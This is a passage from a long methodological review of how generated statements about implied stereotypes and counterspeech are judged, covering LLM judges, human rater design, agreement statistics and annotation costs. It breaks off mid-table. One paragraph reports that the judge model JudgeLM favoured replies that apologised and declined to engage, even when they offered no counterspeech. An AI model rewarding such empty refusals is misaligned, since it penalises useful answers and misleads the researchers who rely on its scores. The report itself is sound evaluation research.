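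The judges were better at ranking replies. Qwen 2.5 72B, a large model from Alibaba, reached a rank correlation of 0.42 with the experts on coherence, although its kappa with the same prompt was only 0.17. Such a gap can arise when a judge uses the scale differently from the experts. Suppose experts score five replies 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, and a judge scores them 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. The order is identical, so the rank correlation is 1, but the weighted kappa is zero.

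For Qwen 2.5 72B, deriving the winner of a pair from two single scores raised kappa on coherence from 0.25 to 0.35, a difference too large to put down to chance. This probably helped because a judge can score both replies too high and still rank them correctly. If it gives them a 4 and a 3 where the experts would give a 2 and a 1, the first reply still wins. The method did not help across all the models, partly because many gave every reply the same score, which turns every pair into a tie.

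The way Alali and colleagues built the pairs may also have favoured derived comparisons. The experts scored each reply separately and never compared two directly. The researchers called a pair a tie when its two scores were equal, which happened for half the pairs on coherence. In some of those ties, one reply was probably more coherent, and a judge that picked it would have scored lower.

### How far the test can be trusted

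Many of the zeros come from four models. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 22B and both Command R models gave every reply a 1 in 47 of their 48 combinations of prompt and quality. A 1 is the worst score for relevance but the best for aggressiveness, so these scores can't mean that the models rated the replies as poor. A likelier cause is a technical problem in how the program restricted the models' output to a valid number. Both Command R models reached a kappa of about 0.2 on coherence when they compared pairs, which suggests that they could tell good replies from bad ones to some extent.

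The replies also varied little in quality. Experts gave 95% of them a 1 or a 2 for coherence, and none got a 5. CSEval also contains replies from five language models, including clearly poor ones, but Alali and colleagues used these only as examples in prompts. Testing replies with a wider range of quality would probably have produced higher correlations.

The models mostly date from 2024, and the researchers excluded closed models because others could not reliably repeat the test on them. None of the judges reasoned in writing before answering, even with the "chain-of-thought" prompts, which only added a list of questions to consider. Models released in 2026 are much stronger and usually reason first, so the results are a poor guide to how they would perform. Larger models agreed with the experts more than smaller ones from the same family when comparing pairs, but the difference was not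 significant for single scores.

A language model can agree closely with another model but poorly with experts. On coherence, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B reached a kappa of 0.76 with each other, while OLMo 2 32B reached only 0.21 with the experts. On suitableness, two judges reached 0.75 with each other, but OLMo 2 32B never exceeded 0.04 with the experts. The models may make the same mistakes in judging whether a reply is usable, or the experts, who gave half of these replies the lowest mark, may have been too severe. The data don't show which explanation is right. In either case, a researcher could not have inferred from the judges' agreement with each other whether they agreed with the experts.

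*Deconstructing Stereotypes* relied partly on such agreement. Two of its three judges were also among the models it tested, so the researchers added a third and checked that all three gave similar scores. One of the three was Llama 3.1 8B, which gave every reply a 1 in Alali and colleagues' test. It may well have worked with a different prompt, but its agreement with two other small models is weak evidence that it did.

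### Why a judge can rank systems well and single outputs badly

Other studies of counterspeech are more favourable. In *A LLM-Based Ranking Method for the Evaluation of Automatic Counter-Narrative Generation*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2024) ran a tournament between nine sources of replies: four language models, each with and without fine-tuning, and the human-written references. The judge was JudgeLM, a model trained on GPT-4's evaluations of other models' answers. For every message, it compared each pair of replies. The winner got one point, and a tie gave each reply half a point.

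Three people judged 720 of the same comparisons, covering 20 messages. Zubiaga and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human ranking of the nine sources and JudgeLM's. BERTScore, the best of the older metrics, reached 0.50.

Ranking the nine sources by their printed scores gives a correlation of 0.70, not 0.88. JudgeLM gave the human-written replies 8.98% of the points, the sixth-highest share, but the paper ranks them third. The 8.98 is unlikely to be a misprint, because the nine shares add up to 100 and reproduce the paper's other correlation, 0.73, which uses the scores instead of the ranks. With only nine sources, the 95% interval for the 0.70 correlation is about 0.07 to 0.93, so JudgeLM's lead over BERTScore is uncertain.

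Even so, a high correlation across systems would not contradict the low agreement that Alali and colleagues found for single replies. Suppose system A always writes a better reply than system B, but a judge picks the better reply only 60% of the time. For any one message, the judge is only slightly better than a coin toss. But over 100 messages, it will pick A's reply more often than B's about 97% of the time if its errors are independent.

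As with overlap metrics, adding more messages doesn't help if the errors consistently favour one system, and JudgeLM's errors may have done this. Zubiaga and colleagues found that JudgeLM gave higher scores to longer, more detailed replies, while people preferred shorter, more direct ones. It also gave higher scores to factual-sounding claims, which it couldn't check. This may be why people ranked the human-written replies second, while JudgeLM's scores ranked them sixth.

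Zheng, Ross and Magdy raise a similar concern in *Validating Automatic Evaluation of Controllable Counterspeech Generation* about classifiers that label the strategy or intent of a reply. They point out that researchers mainly use these labels to compare models, and that the comparisons are questionable when the classifier is only modestly accurate.

Refining a judge's instructions can improve its ratings. In *CSEval*, Hengle, Padhi and colleagues (2025) used expert ratings to calibrate the prompt, and their judge correlated with human ratings better than ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore did. On the same benchmark, GPT-4 did much better than the open-weight models they tried, so Alali and colleagues may have excluded the strongest judges available. Jones and colleagues also found that their judges matched human scores better than other metrics did. But similarity metrics correlate so poorly with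 ratings of counterspeech that beating them is weak evidence that a judge is good.

### Stories without references

A judge is most useful for free continuation and conversation, where there is usually no reference. Asking it only whether a story is biased would leave most of the decision to the judge. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses a more factual question instead.

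One evaluation builds on BBQ, a set of short passages with multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. In one passage, a man and a woman have each dropped out of graduate school. One plans to get married and adopt children, and the other has a new opportunity working for an uncle, but the passage doesn't say which person has which plan. A model continues the story, and GPT-4 then reads the whole text and answers who decided to pursue a different career. The model has followed the stereotype if the answer is the man and gone against it if the answer is the woman. GPT-4 can also answer that the story doesn't make this clear.

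A single story is not enough, because a model might just assume that "one" means whichever person the passage mentioned first. Jin and colleagues therefore have the model write two stories, swapping the order of the man and the woman. A model that always matches "one" to the first person will follow the stereotype in one story and go against it in the other. They count such a pair as neutral, along with pairs in which both stories leave the matter open:

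neutrality = (pairs with opposite results + pairs left open twice) / all pairs

bias = (stereotyped pairs − counter-stereotyped pairs) / all pairs

The second formula counts a pair fully if both stories follow the stereotype or both go against it, and half if only one of them leaves the matter open. For GPT-4o's English stories, 45.6% of pairs had opposite results and 11.7% had two stories that left the matter open, so neutrality was 57.3%. Both stories followed the stereotype in 22.5% of pairs, while in 7.2% one followed it and the other left the matter open. Both went against the stereotype in 7.0%, while in 6.0% one went against it and the other left the matter open. The bias score is therefore (22.5 + 3.6) − (7.0 + 3.0), or 16.1 points.

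All ten models had positive bias scores, from 10 to 18 points in English and from 13 to 25 in Korean. Models that showed more bias on BBQ's multiple-choice questions did not tend to have higher scores, so a multiple-choice test would have been a poor substitute for reading the stories.

The evidence for GPT-4 as a reader is good but incomplete. It answered 97% of BBQ's questions correctly, and its answers showed a bias of less than one point, much smaller than the biases it was measuring. But BBQ's passages are only a few sentences long. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may make more mistakes on longer texts, and they did not check it against stories that people had labelled. The method also detects only the stereotype in the question, so a question about careers would miss a story that is neutral about careers but demeans women in another way.

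Results depend more on the judge when the question is less factual. In *From Individuals to Interactions*, Xu and Wang (2025) had six models write stories about a man and a woman, then asked judges which character had the higher social status. For stories by two versions of Qwen, one judge rated the man higher slightly more often, while another, Mistral-Small-24B, rated the woman higher more often. Both judges rated the woman higher more often in GPT-4o's stories, but the gap was 13 points with one judge and 25 with the other. A researcher using only one judge would not have seen these differences.

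### Checking judges of conversations

Researchers who use language models to judge conversations often check the judgments against a small sample labeled by people. Nikeghbal and colleagues used three judges to decide whether models endorsed biased opinions. Two were Llama 3.3 70B, prompted in one case to assess bias directly and in the other to identify the logical relation between the opinion and the answer. The third was Granite Guardian, an IBM model for detecting harmful content.

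Four people each labelled 300 outputs, two using one Llama prompt as instructions and two using the other. The kappas between people with the same instructions were 0.54 and 0.55. Granite's average kappa with the people was only 0.10. It agreed with each Llama judge on about two thirds of outputs, but most outputs were unbiased, so two judges that rarely answer "biased" will often agree by chance. The kappa between the two Llama judges was 0.53. The table of agreement figures omits the most useful comparison, the kappa between each Llama judge and the people.

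*DyMT-ESB* used GPT-4o-mini to label every turn of a conversation as biased or unbiased. The paper's definition of bias includes answers that justify a stereotype without stating it, and excludes those that mention a stereotype to reject it. Three of the paper's authors labelled 125 turns from 25 conversations, and their majority label matched GPT-4o-mini's for 79% of turns.

Whether 79% agreement is good depends on how the evaluator corrects for chance. The main text reports 0.70 on Gwet's AC1, which is more stable than kappa when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, given in an appendix, is only 0.31. Agreement among the three people shows a similar gap, with an AC1 of 0.76 and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.35.

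The 79% agreement and the AC1 of 0.70 are both correct, and together they can be used to estimate the counts. For two labels, AC1 takes chance agreement to be 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of turns labelled biased. The two figures imply that π is about 18%, or roughly 46 "biased" labels from the judge and the people combined. They disagreed on 26 turns, which account for 26 of those labels, so the other 20 come from about 10 turns that both labelled biased. They therefore agreed on fewer than a third of the roughly 36 turns that either labelled biased. Most of the 79% comes from turns that both considered harmless.

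The authors later reread the turns on which they had disagreed with the judge, this time seeing its label and explanation. They accepted most of its labels, and agreement rose to 97%. Some of the first disagreements may well have been borderline cases, but a plausible explanation can also persuade people to accept a wrong label. The authors warn against treating the 97% as an independent measure.

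*DyMT-ESB* counts a conversation as biased if the judge flags any of its turns, so mistakes on single turns can add up. If a judge wrongly flagged 4% of harmless turns, with independent errors, it would flag about 18% of harmless five-turn conversations. The paper's averages for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models lie between 18% and 20%. People found biased turns too, which suggests that some of the bias is real, but a sample of 125 turns is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate high enough to matter.

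### Errors that judges share

Researchers sometimes use several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only about 10% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time.

In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) used four models with five prompts each, making 20 automatic annotators, to label 2,459 YouTube comments that people had already coded. The published results focus on whether a comment was rational, meaning that it gave reasons. Most annotators matched the human label about 85% of the time.

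At least 13 of the 20 models matched the human label on only about 80% of comments. On the remaining fifth, at least eight models departed from the human label in the same way. If each model had made independent errors on 15% of comments, at least 13 would have matched the human label on nearly every comment. The best-fitting simulation instead assumed that the models had a common answer of their own and varied randomly around it.

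Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because the 20 automatic annotators used only four models and four of the five prompts were versions of the same instructions. Still, the shared errors affected a research finding. Comments on satirical videos were no more or less rational than comments on other videos according to the human labels, but more rational according to every automatic annotator. For most of the automatic annotators, the difference from the human result was statistically significant.

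Stolwijk and colleagues compared each annotator's F1 score, a standard measure of how well its labels match people's, with the error in its final result. For rationality, annotators with higher F1 scores had larger errors, so choosing the judge with the highest F1 score would not have solved the problem. The comments were not about stereotypes, so the size of the effect may differ for biased text. But anyone who uses a judge's labels to compare groups or models without correcting them with a sample of human labels runs the same risk.

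### Offensive wording and safety training

Developers train most chat models to avoid hateful content, and this training could affect how the models judge it. If a model marks down offensive wording, it could score "black people are worth less" below a vague sentence such as "this joke relies on a racial stereotype" for the rainbow joke, although only the first is what the joke implies.

There is some evidence of this tendency in the tournament, where JudgeLM ranked Llama 2 Chat without fine-tuning higher than people did. Zubiaga and colleagues noticed that JudgeLM favoured answers that began by declining to endorse hate speech, including some that apologised and offered no counterspeech. They suggest that it learned this preference from the evaluations in its training data, because OpenAI's models often respond the same way. Larger versions of JudgeLM ranked Llama 2 Chat lower, so the problem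 may shrink as judges improve.

Nikeghbal and colleagues found a different kind of over-flagging in one set of outputs, where Granite and the Llama judge that checked directly for bias flagged crude language even when it wasn't aimed at the group in question. The Llama judge that checked the logical relation often did not. When the two Llama judges disagreed on these outputs, the logical-relation judge matched the majority of the four human annotators 83% of the time. Tone seems to affect a judge less when the judge is asked a precise question about what a text claims, which is encouraging for evaluating implied statements.

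Neither study compared the same judge with and without safety training, so neither isolates the effect of that training. Judges can also miss bias. Granite flagged fewer outputs than the other two judges, and Nikeghbal and colleagues think this may be because it was trained on shorter texts than the long, hedged answers it had to label.

Content filters may keep some texts from reaching the judge. Jin and colleagues ran OpenAI's models mainly through a Microsoft service that filtered out some of their requests, so they had to send those directly to OpenAI. An evaluator who dropped the blocked requests would probably lose the most offensive examples, and the average score would then cover a milder set of texts than the model produced.

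## How people judge a statement against a reference, and how far they agree

Researchers test metrics and LLM judges by comparing them with human ratings, so the ratings need to be good. Two people reading the same post and generated statement may disagree because the instructions were vague, because one of them was careless, or because they understand the post differently. Each problem needs a different remedy, and a published agreement figure seldom shows which one caused the disagreement.

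### Designing the rating form

An evaluator must first decide what the raters will see. For *Tox-BART*, the raters saw the post, its references, its target group and one output from each of two systems, without the systems' names. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, fine-tuned GPT-3 models to follow a chosen set of values. They also hid which model wrote each text and showed the texts in random order. Hiding the names stops raters from favouring the system they expect to win, but it works less well when the systems have recognisable styles. After a few posts, a rater could probably tell a fine-tuned model that always follows the template from a chatbot that writes "Racist stereotype about black people".

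The wording of the questions matters as much. The *Tox-BART* instructions for scoring specificity from 1 to 5 exclude correctness, then in the next sentence describe specificity as a check of semantic correctness. Two raters could both follow these instructions, and one could give a detailed but wrong statement a 5 while the other gives it a 1. The paper reports averages and standard deviations but no agreement statistic, so a reader can't tell how often this happened.

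Zhou and colleagues had raters judge their COBRA explanations on a four-point scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely", with no midpoint, so raters had to choose likely or unlikely. Raters who found an explanation unlikely could type a better one. They could also tick a box to report that they had trouble understanding the remark, or that the speaker, listener or situation seemed implausible. Without such a box, a confused rater has to guess, and the evaluator can't distinguish the guess from an opinion.

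Free continuation has no reference, so raters can use a written standard instead. Solaiman and Dennison wrote a position for each sensitive topic, such as that the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. Three people scored each text from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the position. The researchers chose three raters so that one could break a tie, but three raters can still give three different scores, such as 2, 3 and 5.

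### One output on a rating form

In one SBIC joke, a friend assumes a woman is a lesbian because she has short hair. The speaker answers that you can't assume that, because she isn't obese. The reference statements are that lesbian women are fat and that they are unattractive. The *Tox-BART* system generated "lesbians have short hair".

The table shows how three careful raters might answer four yes/no questions about this output. The answers are invented.

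| Question | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the output name the same group as the references? | yes | yes | yes |
| Does it make the same claim as at least one reference? | no | no | no |
| Does the post convey the claim in the output? | yes | yes | no |
| Is that claim the main point of the post? | no | no | no |

Raters A and B accept the claim because the joke works only if the reader knows the stereotype about short hair. Rater C rejects it because the speaker dismisses that stereotype before replacing it with another. Both readings are defensible, and a guideline could resolve the disagreement by stating whether a stereotype counts if it appears only to set up the punchline.

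The output would fail if evaluators asked only whether it matches a reference, but would pass by two votes to one if they asked only whether the post conveys the claim. *Tox-BART* treats the output as valid but missing from the references. The last question probably matters most to a moderator, because an explanation that mentions short hair leaves out the insult about weight.

### Should raters see the reference?

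Raters sometimes need the reference to understand the post. Hate groups use codes such as #WPWW, which stands for "white pride world wide". ElSherief and colleagues found such codes in 15 of 100 implicitly hateful posts that their classifier had missed. A rater who doesn't know the code can't tell what the post implies, but can still compare an output with a reference.

A reference also gives every rater the same standard. Judging whether a post is prejudiced depends heavily on the rater's own beliefs, but with a reference, raters instead judge whether two sentences make the same claim, which depends less on those beliefs.

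The main drawback is that raters may reject anything the references omit, as with the stereotype about short hair. The references can also be poor. For a joke about a child who survived the Sandy Hook school shooting, the SBIC references include "are losers" and "everyone else is dead". A rater who judged against these could easily mark down a better answer.

Huang, Kwak and An (2023), in *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, measured how far an explanation can sway people. They asked crowd workers whether each of 159 Latent Hatred tweets that ChatGPT had judged harmless or unclear was hateful. A "yes" counted as +1, a "no" as −1 and "not sure" as 0. Workers who saw only the tweet averaged −0.41. When workers also saw the implied statement from the dataset, the average rose to 0.29, so the typical verdict changed from harmless to hateful. With ChatGPT's explanation, the average was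 −0.52.

The paper describes the drop from −0.41 to −0.52 as highly significant (t = −13.75). That t-value is far too large for such a small gap between two sets of 159 tweets and would fit the gap between the two kinds of explanation much better. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the human-written statements influenced the workers, but weak evidence that ChatGPT's explanations did. It doesn't show whether the human-written statements misled the workers or helped them understand posts they had misread.

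An evaluator can get most of the benefit of both designs by collecting answers in two steps. Raters first see only the post and the output, and judge whether the post conveys the output's claim. They then see the references and judge whether the output matches one. This takes longer, but it lets the evaluator count outputs that fit the post but match no reference. If raters see the references from the start, they will mistake some of those outputs for errors.

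### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, which is how often two judgements of the same item match. It does not correct for matches that happen by chance. Two raters who each answer "no" to 95% of posts at random will agree on about 90% of them.

Kappa, alpha and AC1 all correct for luck in the same way as the earlier formula for Cohen's kappa. They differ mainly in what they count as chance:

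- **Cohen's kappa** compares two raters. It supposes that each guesses "yes" as often as that rater actually answered "yes".
- **Fleiss' kappa** works for three or more raters and uses the rate of "yes" answers among all of them.
- **Krippendorff's alpha** also uses the overall rate, but starts from disagreement: α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement. It can handle missing ratings, and it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.
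- **Gwet's AC1** supposes that raters guess only on hard items, so its chance level is low when either answer is rare.

The next table compares two invented yes/no questions, each answered by two raters for 100 posts. The raters disagree on six posts for each question, but "yes" is rare for one question and common for the other.

| | "Yes" is rare | "Yes" is common |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters answer "yes" | 1 | 47 |
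| Only rater A answers "yes" | 3 | 3 |
| Only rater B answers "yes" | 3 | 3 |
| Both raters answer "no" | 93 | 47 |
| Percentage agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

In the case where "yes" is rare, each rater answers "yes" for 4% of posts. Two people guessing at this rate would agree on 0.04² + 0.96², or 92.3%, of posts. The raters agreed on 94%, which is 1.7 percentage points above chance out of a possible 7.7, so kappa is 1.7/7.7, or 0.22.

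The low kappa reflects a real problem, not just a quirk of the formula. Of the seven posts that got a "yes" from at least one rater, only one got a "yes" from both, so an evaluator who wants to find the "yes" posts can't rely on these labels. AC1 is more useful to someone who only needs most labels to be right. Publishing the four counts lets readers calculate either measure.

In SBIC, for example, workers judged whether a post's author seemed to belong to the group the post targeted. Sap and colleagues report that the workers agreed 94% of the time, but alpha was only 0.17. About 5% of the answers were "yes", and the researchers also consider the question subtle. Workers also agreed 94% of the time on whether a post had sexual content, but there alpha was 0.62 and about 8% of the answers were "yes".

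AC1 comes to about 0.93 for both questions, so it would not show the difference between them. The published rates imply that when one worker reported sexual content, another worker agreed about 60% of the time. When one worker reported that the author belonged to the target group, another agreed about a third of the time or less.

### Agreement in SBIC, Latent Hatred and COBRA

| Dataset and question | Raters per item | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
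|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC: could the post offend? | 3 crowd workers | 76% of pairs | alpha 0.51 |
| SBIC: did the author mean to offend? | 3 crowd workers | 75% of pairs | alpha 0.46 |
| SBIC: is it about a group? | 3 crowd workers | 74% of pairs | alpha 0.48 |
| SBIC: which group? | 3 crowd workers | 80.2% of pairs | alpha 0.50 |
| SBIC: average over all questions | 3 crowd workers | 82.4% of pairs | alpha 0.45 |
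| Latent Hatred: explicit hate, implicit hate or neither? | 3 crowd workers | majority on 95.3%, unanimous on 45.6% | – |
| Latent Hatred: which kind of implicit hate? | crowd workers | under 30%, statistic not named | – |
| Latent Hatred: which kind of implicit hate? | 3 trained assistants | – | Fleiss' kappa 0.61, later 0.55 |
| COBRA: is the explanation likely? | 3 screened crowd workers | 89.1% of pairs | kappa 0.78, with chance fixed at 50% |

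SBIC's average agreement of 82.4% is slightly inflated because it includes the two questions with 94% agreement, to which nearly everyone answered "no". The other four questions average 76%.

The SBIC figures measure workers' agreement on the questions that lead up to the stereotype, but not on the stereotype itself. Workers wrote the stereotypes in their own words, so measuring agreement on them would require someone to decide which sentences mean the same thing.

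An alpha of 0.45 is low for a single worker's rating, but by the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three such ratings has a reliability of 0.71. Reaching 0.90 would take 11 raters. The formula assumes that raters differ at random, so it doesn't apply when they are split into two camps, because a larger panel would be divided the same way.

The 95.3% majority rate for Latent Hatred is very little evidence of agreement. In the final labels, about 69% of tweets are not hateful, 26% are implicitly hateful and 5% are explicitly hateful. Three workers answering at random in those proportions would produce a majority on about 95% of tweets and be unanimous on about 35%. The observed unanimity of 45.6% is therefore some evidence of real agreement, though not much. ElSherief and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation of 0.616, which they call moderate, but that version of the statistic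 measures the reliability of several raters' average and overstates the reliability of any one rater.

### Crowd workers and trained raters

The same crowd workers found it much harder to label the six kinds of implicit hate. ElSherief and colleagues tried three batches of about 200 tweets, got less than 30% agreement and stopped using crowd workers for this task. They then trained three research assistants on seven small batches, discussing the disagreements after each one. On the next 150 tweets, the assistants reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61. A second check halfway through the work gave 0.55.

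If the 30% is percentage agreement, it can't be compared directly with a kappa of 0.61. But the category frequencies suggest that a kappa of 0.61 corresponds to agreement on roughly 70% of pairs, so the assistants' agreement was at least twice the crowd's, whichever statistic the 30% is.

Better agreement doesn't prove better judgement, because training can teach people a shared convention as well as a skill. The assistants may have applied different standards from the crowd, since they marked about 15% of the tweets that the crowd had labelled implicitly hateful as not hateful at all. Outside the two checks, only one assistant labelled each tweet, so the final categories include individual mistakes that no vote could correct.

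Trained raters aren't always necessary. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites 2008 research in which the combined answers of non-experts matched expert quality on several language tasks. Non-experts could probably also match experts in judging whether an output names women or men, but they may not in judging whether a joke is mainly about weight or hair. When raters scored hate explanations for *Chain of Explanation*, alpha was 0.14 for crowd workers and 0.35 for research assistants after the most disputed items were dropped, so training helped there, but the task was still difficult.

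Zhou and colleagues took a middle course by giving 300 crowd workers a qualifying test, which 109 passed. The test selected people who understood the task as the researchers did, which must account for some of the later agreement. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made the ratings prescriptive, meaning that raters applied the researchers' standard instead of giving their own views.

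### Why people agree more about plausibility than about categories

At least two of three raters chose "likely" for 97% of the COBRA explanations, and all three did for 84%. For the three broad labels in Latent Hatred, majority agreement was similar at 95.3%, but unanimous agreement was much lower at 45.6%, even though classifying a remark seems easier than explaining it.

This is partly because raters can accept the same explanation while interpreting the post differently. One person might read the post about hiring women as a claim about women's ability, and another as a complaint about diversity targets. Both could accept "women are less competent" as a likely implication, but they might well choose different categories if they had to pick one.

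The categories in Latent Hatred also overlap, as ElSherief and colleagues acknowledge. They use the tweet "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans" as an example of irony, but someone could reasonably call it a grievance, so two raters could agree on what the tweet means and still label it differently.

The other reason is that most of the COBRA explanations were good. The published kappa of 0.78 fits a formula that sets chance agreement at 50% regardless of how the raters answered. But the percentages imply that about 94% of individual answers were "likely", and raters who chose "likely" at random that often would agree on 88% of pairs. With chance agreement that high, Fleiss' kappa would be only about 0.1. This is a rough estimate, because it treats the four-point scale as a choice between likely and unlikely and pools all seven kinds of explanation.

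So the 97% is good evidence that GPT-3.5's explanations seemed reasonable to most of the screened workers, but the workers hardly agreed on which explanations were bad. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the workers had different standards for a good explanation. One worker rejected the explanation that a remark implied Chinese immigrants were in America only because it is a "melting pot", and suggested a replacement with almost the same meaning.

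A generic stereotype also passes easily as a plausible implication of a post. For example, "Muslims are terrorists" may seem a likely implication of many hostile posts about Muslims, including some that make a different point. Evaluators who ask whether a statement is plausible should therefore also ask whether it is the post's main point, and expect less agreement on the second question.

### Careless errors and different views

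Researchers classify the causes of disagreement differently. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists poor task design or careless work, ambiguous texts, and differences in the raters' perspectives. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) cites a scheme that counts ambiguity, missing information, and sloppy work as noise, and treats only subjective differences separately. For implied statements, it seems better not to treat ambiguity as noise, because disagreement can reflect a real difference in what the statement means. For example, raters may disagree about a compliment because it is an insult in one setting and harmless in another.

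Careless rating is common enough to affect majority votes. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the US judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They removed 19 of the raters (15%), mostly for working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. If an evaluator drew panels of three at random from all 123, about 40% would include at least one of those 19 people, who would decide the vote whenever the other two raters disagreed.

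Checks for fast or repetitive answers catch only obvious inattention, since an inattentive rater who works slowly and varies the answers will pass. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they still lack a good way to separate sincere disagreement from error. One practical check is to give raters some items twice. Someone with an unusual but settled view should give the same answer both times, while someone who is guessing often won't.

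Annotators' beliefs can produce large and consistent differences in their ratings. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and then answer questionnaires about their attitudes. Five of the posts were prejudiced against Black people but contained no swearing, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less offensive (correlation −0.51) and less racist (−0.57) they found these posts. People who thought hate speech does serious harm gave higher ratings on both, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.53.

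The raters' race mattered much less. On a five-point scale, Black participants rated the five posts 3.85 for offensiveness on average and white participants 3.59, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts. A racially balanced panel may therefore still be skewed in the attitudes that affect the ratings most. When the study also had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six raters per post, the link with racist beliefs appeared again but was weaker.

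These participants judged how offensive a post was. Beliefs should have less effect on judging whether a generated statement matches a reference, but they can influence the references themselves. SBIC workers saw the question about stereotypes only if they thought a post could offend someone, so a worker who saw nothing wrong with the remark about Black doctors would have left no implied statement. Some blanks in the corpus may therefore reflect a worker's attitudes rather than a harmless post. SBIC recorded only broad demographic information, which isn't enough to check this.

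### Majority vote or the full spread

Most evaluators reduce several ratings to a majority label or an average, which is convenient and sometimes right. For example, if two raters see that an output names women and one misreads it as naming men, the evaluator should use the majority label, because reporting the split as a difference of perspective would preserve a mistake.

When raters really do see a post differently, a small panel is unreliable. If 60% of people would judge that a post conveys a certain stereotype, a random panel of three will reach the opposite verdict 35% of the time. A two-to-one vote also can't show whether opinion in the wider population is evenly divided or nearly unanimous. DICES has 104 usable ratings for every conversation, which is enough to tell these cases apart but far more than most projects can collect.

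A vote can also exclude the people a post is about. Only 4% of SBIC workers were Black. If workers annotated similar numbers of posts and panels formed at random, nearly nine in ten panels of three had no Black member. This may have changed few labels, since race predicted ratings only weakly in *Annotators with Attitudes*, but we can't tell from the votes of panels with no Black member.

Using expert labels doesn't settle what counts as harmful. In DICES, Google's safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. The experts rated 30% of conversations unsafe that the crowd rated safe, and the reverse happened in 4%. The experts write the safety guidelines, so they are a good authority on what Google's rules prohibit, but not necessarily on what users find harmful.

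*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) argues that disagreement is part of what makes a task subjective, so there is no single true label to recover. Its method samples people to cover the range of viewpoints and keeps those viewpoints separate in the later analysis. This suits a study of how the public understands a post, but is less suitable for a platform, which has to decide whether to remove the post and may have good reason to give less weight to raters who see nothing wrong with open prejudice.

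For implied statements, the best way to combine ratings probably depends on the question. A majority vote is fine for judging whether two sentences name the same group, because that question usually has a right answer. Whether the post conveys the claim often has no right answer, so the evaluator should report how many raters said yes. An average isn't enough, because scores of 3, 3 and 3 have the same average as 1, 3 and 5. Publishing the individual ratings as well lets other researchers apply a different rule later.

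The choice of agreement measure also affects comparisons between groups of raters. In DICES, Latine raters were the racial group that agreed most with one another according to a standard reliability coefficient, but white raters agreed most according to the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. Researchers who reported only one of these measures could have reached a misleading conclusion about which group has the most uniform views.

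### Crowd workers who use language models

All these methods depend on the answers coming from people, which is no longer safe to assume on some platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones in July and August 2025. They looked for signs that participants had used a language model for at least one written answer, relying heavily on records of copying and pasting. They found such signs for under 10% of participants on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, the marketplace that supplied the raters for SBIC and COBRA.

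Each group had only about 50 people, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a model. They also counted people who might have used one only to polish their grammar. Even so, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. All the participants had approval rates above 98% on their platforms, so this common filter offered little protection. Huang, Kwak and An used the same threshold to recruit workers to judge tweets.

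Prolific may not be as safe as this survey suggests. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* cites a study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. It also reviews countermeasures, such as blocking copy and paste or showing the questions as images, and concludes that they reduce this use but don't end it. Xu and Malkin found no suspected use among 50 Prolific participants whom they had simply asked not to use AI. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, answer quality fell.

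These figures come from written answers. The rate is probably lower for tasks that only require ticking boxes, since pasting a post into a chatbot takes longer than choosing a number. Software agents that control a web browser could complete the whole form without that extra effort. Xu and Malkin saw no agents among their participants. When they tested three agents, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for people, so asking participants whether they are AI may catch some of them.

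If several workers rely on the same model, their ratings will tend to match, and the agreement statistics will improve even though fewer people have read the post. An unusually high alpha on a subtle question is therefore a reason to check the data. The risk that workers use a model is greater for references than for ratings, because references require writing. The workers who wrote the references for SBIC and Latent Hatred finished before ChatGPT existed, but anyone collecting new ones should record keystrokes, as Xu and Malkin recommend, as some evidence that a person wrote them.

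## What manual evaluation costs in money, time and exposure to harm

Researchers who skip human ratings usually have practical reasons. Alali and colleagues, for example, write that manual assessment of counterspeech does not scale and puts severe emotional strain on the people who do it. For implied statements, cost is less of an obstacle than it seems, but the emotional strain is hard to measure and prevent.

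### A budget for the SBIC test set

Sridhar and Yang compared eight systems on SBIC, which has a test set of 4,705 posts. Having three people rate each system's output for every post would require 4,705 × 8 × 3 = 112,920 judgements. At 30 seconds each, that would take 941 hours, or about $11,300 in wages at $12 an hour.

The 30 seconds is a reasonable assumption. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, cite 10 to 30 seconds as the usual time a professional moderator takes to make a decision, and a rater has to read the output as well as the post. The table shows how the wage bill changes with this and other assumptions. The expert rate of $50 an hour is also assumed.

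| | All 4,705 posts | Sample of 400 posts |
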